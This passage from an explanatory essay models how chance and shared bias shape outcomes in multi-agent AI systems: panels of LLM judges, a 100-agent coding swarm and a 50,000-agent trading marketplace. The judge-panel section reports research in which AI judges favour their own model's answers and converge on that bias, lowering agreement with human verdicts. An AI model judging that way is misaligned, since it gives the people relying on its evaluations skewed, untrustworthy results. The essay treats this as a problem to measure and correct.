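The fourth step assumes the groups fail independently. A faulty update that reaches all 10,000 groups at once can make them fail together, so the analyst has to consider this case separately.

### A panel of five judges

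Suppose a company runs 10,000 panels a month, each with five language models that compare a pair of answers. The models on a panel see one another's verdicts and revise their own twice, and the majority decides. No panel sees another's work, so these are 10,000 separate groups with N = 5.

AI judges may prefer answers from their own model. Okawa had panels of six copies of one model compare answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At low sampling temperatures, the judges' initial preference for their own model's answers became a consensus within one or two rounds, and their verdicts matched human verdicts less often.

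Suppose each of the five judges picks its own model's answer 55 per cent of the time when the two answers are equally good. If the judges voted independently, that answer would win about 590 of every 1,000 comparisons. A deterministic model of strong majority followers would predict that it wins all 1,000. Five judges can split in only six ways, from 0–5 to 5–0, so the company doesn't need an approximation. An analyst who knows the judges' response function can calculate the exact probability of each split after every round.

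The company can also test the panel directly at low cost. Running it 20 times on each of 100 comparisons with known answers takes 30,000 model responses. If the panel's verdict on a comparison changes from run to run, chance is affecting the result, and combining several panels' verdicts may help. If the panel is wrong in nearly every run, the judges probably share a bias or lack some information, and the company could use different models or give the judges different information. Lin reports that no single type of reviewer caught every error in Cursor's swarms, but that reviewers with different kinds of errors worked well together.

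The company should also test panels of seven and nine judges if it might enlarge them later. Showing each panel earlier verdicts as precedents would be a bigger change, because thousands of panels could then influence one another, and a few chance verdicts at the start could affect all later ones. The analyst would then have to simulate the whole sequence of panels.

### A team of 100 coding agents

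Suppose five planners and 95 workers build a program together and must choose between two ways of handling errors. They lean slightly toward the first, with the same bias as the copying agents above. The result depends on who makes the choice.

| How the agents choose | Population size | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 copy what they find in the codebase | 100 | The first method wins in 98% of projects |
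| The planners copy one another and the workers obey | 5 | The first method wins in 55% of projects |
| Each planner chooses alone and its workers obey | 1 for each planner | Both methods appear in 94% of projects |

Cursor has met the problem in the last row in practice. Lin calls it split-brain design, in which planners that don't know about each other build the same thing in different ways. One run of the older system produced three separate packages for handling the database language SQL. Cursor responded by requiring planners to make sure that no two parts of the team decide the same question. This prevents incompatible designs but can leave the choice to one planner, in which case a larger team no longer makes that choice more predictable.

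Run length also matters, because the 98 per cent applies only if the agents keep copying until they agree. If each agent makes only ten comparisons, the first method's share averages about 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, and most projects will contain both methods.

Repeating full-scale runs is expensive. Each attempt by Cursor's new swarm to rebuild the database program SQLite cost between $1,339 and $10,565, depending on the models. At those prices, 300 runs would cost between $0.4 million and $3.2 million. Lin found that major problems tended to recur across many agents, so a few full runs can still reveal common faults. But a few runs are unlikely to include any of the 2 per cent of projects in which the second method wins. To estimate that rate, the analyst can put the choice into a short prompt, measure the agents' responses and simulate the team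 thousands of times.

A deterministic model may be good enough for predicting the team's average output, including time lost waiting for shared files, provided the analyst fits it to teams of about this size. It is not suitable for predicting which error-handling method the team will use if the planners choose it. If all 100 agents take part in the choice and have time to agree, the model's prediction is right in 98 per cent of projects. That accuracy may be acceptable for a choice of coding style, but not if the second method would create a security hole.

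### A marketplace of 50,000 agents

Suppose 50,000 trading agents choose between a new shared protocol and an old method. They have the same payoffs as in the earlier stag hunt, where the new protocol spreads if more than 25 per cent of a large population uses it and otherwise dies out. Imitation strength is 1, and any agent can trade with and copy any other.

At this size, the standard deviation around the threshold is about 0.2 percentage points, so chance matters only when the starting share is within about half a point of 25 per cent. From a start of 30 per cent, the deterministic equation reliably predicts that 99 per cent of agents will use the protocol after about nine comparisons each. The analyst's measurements are now the main source of uncertainty. If the estimate of the threshold has a margin of error of 3 points, the analyst cannot predict the outcome from a start of 27 per cent,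 even though chance plays almost no part.

The conclusion changes if the marketplace consists of 500 separate categories with 100 agents each. If 30 per cent of agents in every category start with the protocol, about 400 categories adopt it and 100 return to the old method, so the operator needs a failure rate per category. If some agents trade in several categories, the analyst should simulate those links, because they may let the protocol spread between categories.

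For the same reason, a trial with 100 agents can mislead the operator of a fully connected marketplace. The protocol can die out in a trial where 30 per cent of agents start on it, or succeed in one where 20 per cent do, although the opposite would almost certainly happen in the full marketplace. If the protocol had a security flaw, a trial in which it died out could be falsely reassuring.

Shared signals can make chance matter even at this size. If all the agents read the same ranking of trading partners, and random changes in it give their choices a correlation of 0.01, their combined behaviour fluctuates like that of about 100 independent agents. A change in the ranking then typically moves the protocol's share by about 4 points. From a start of 30 per cent, one unusually large change could push the share below the threshold. A single deterministic forecast is not enough when all the agents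 see the same fluctuating signal.
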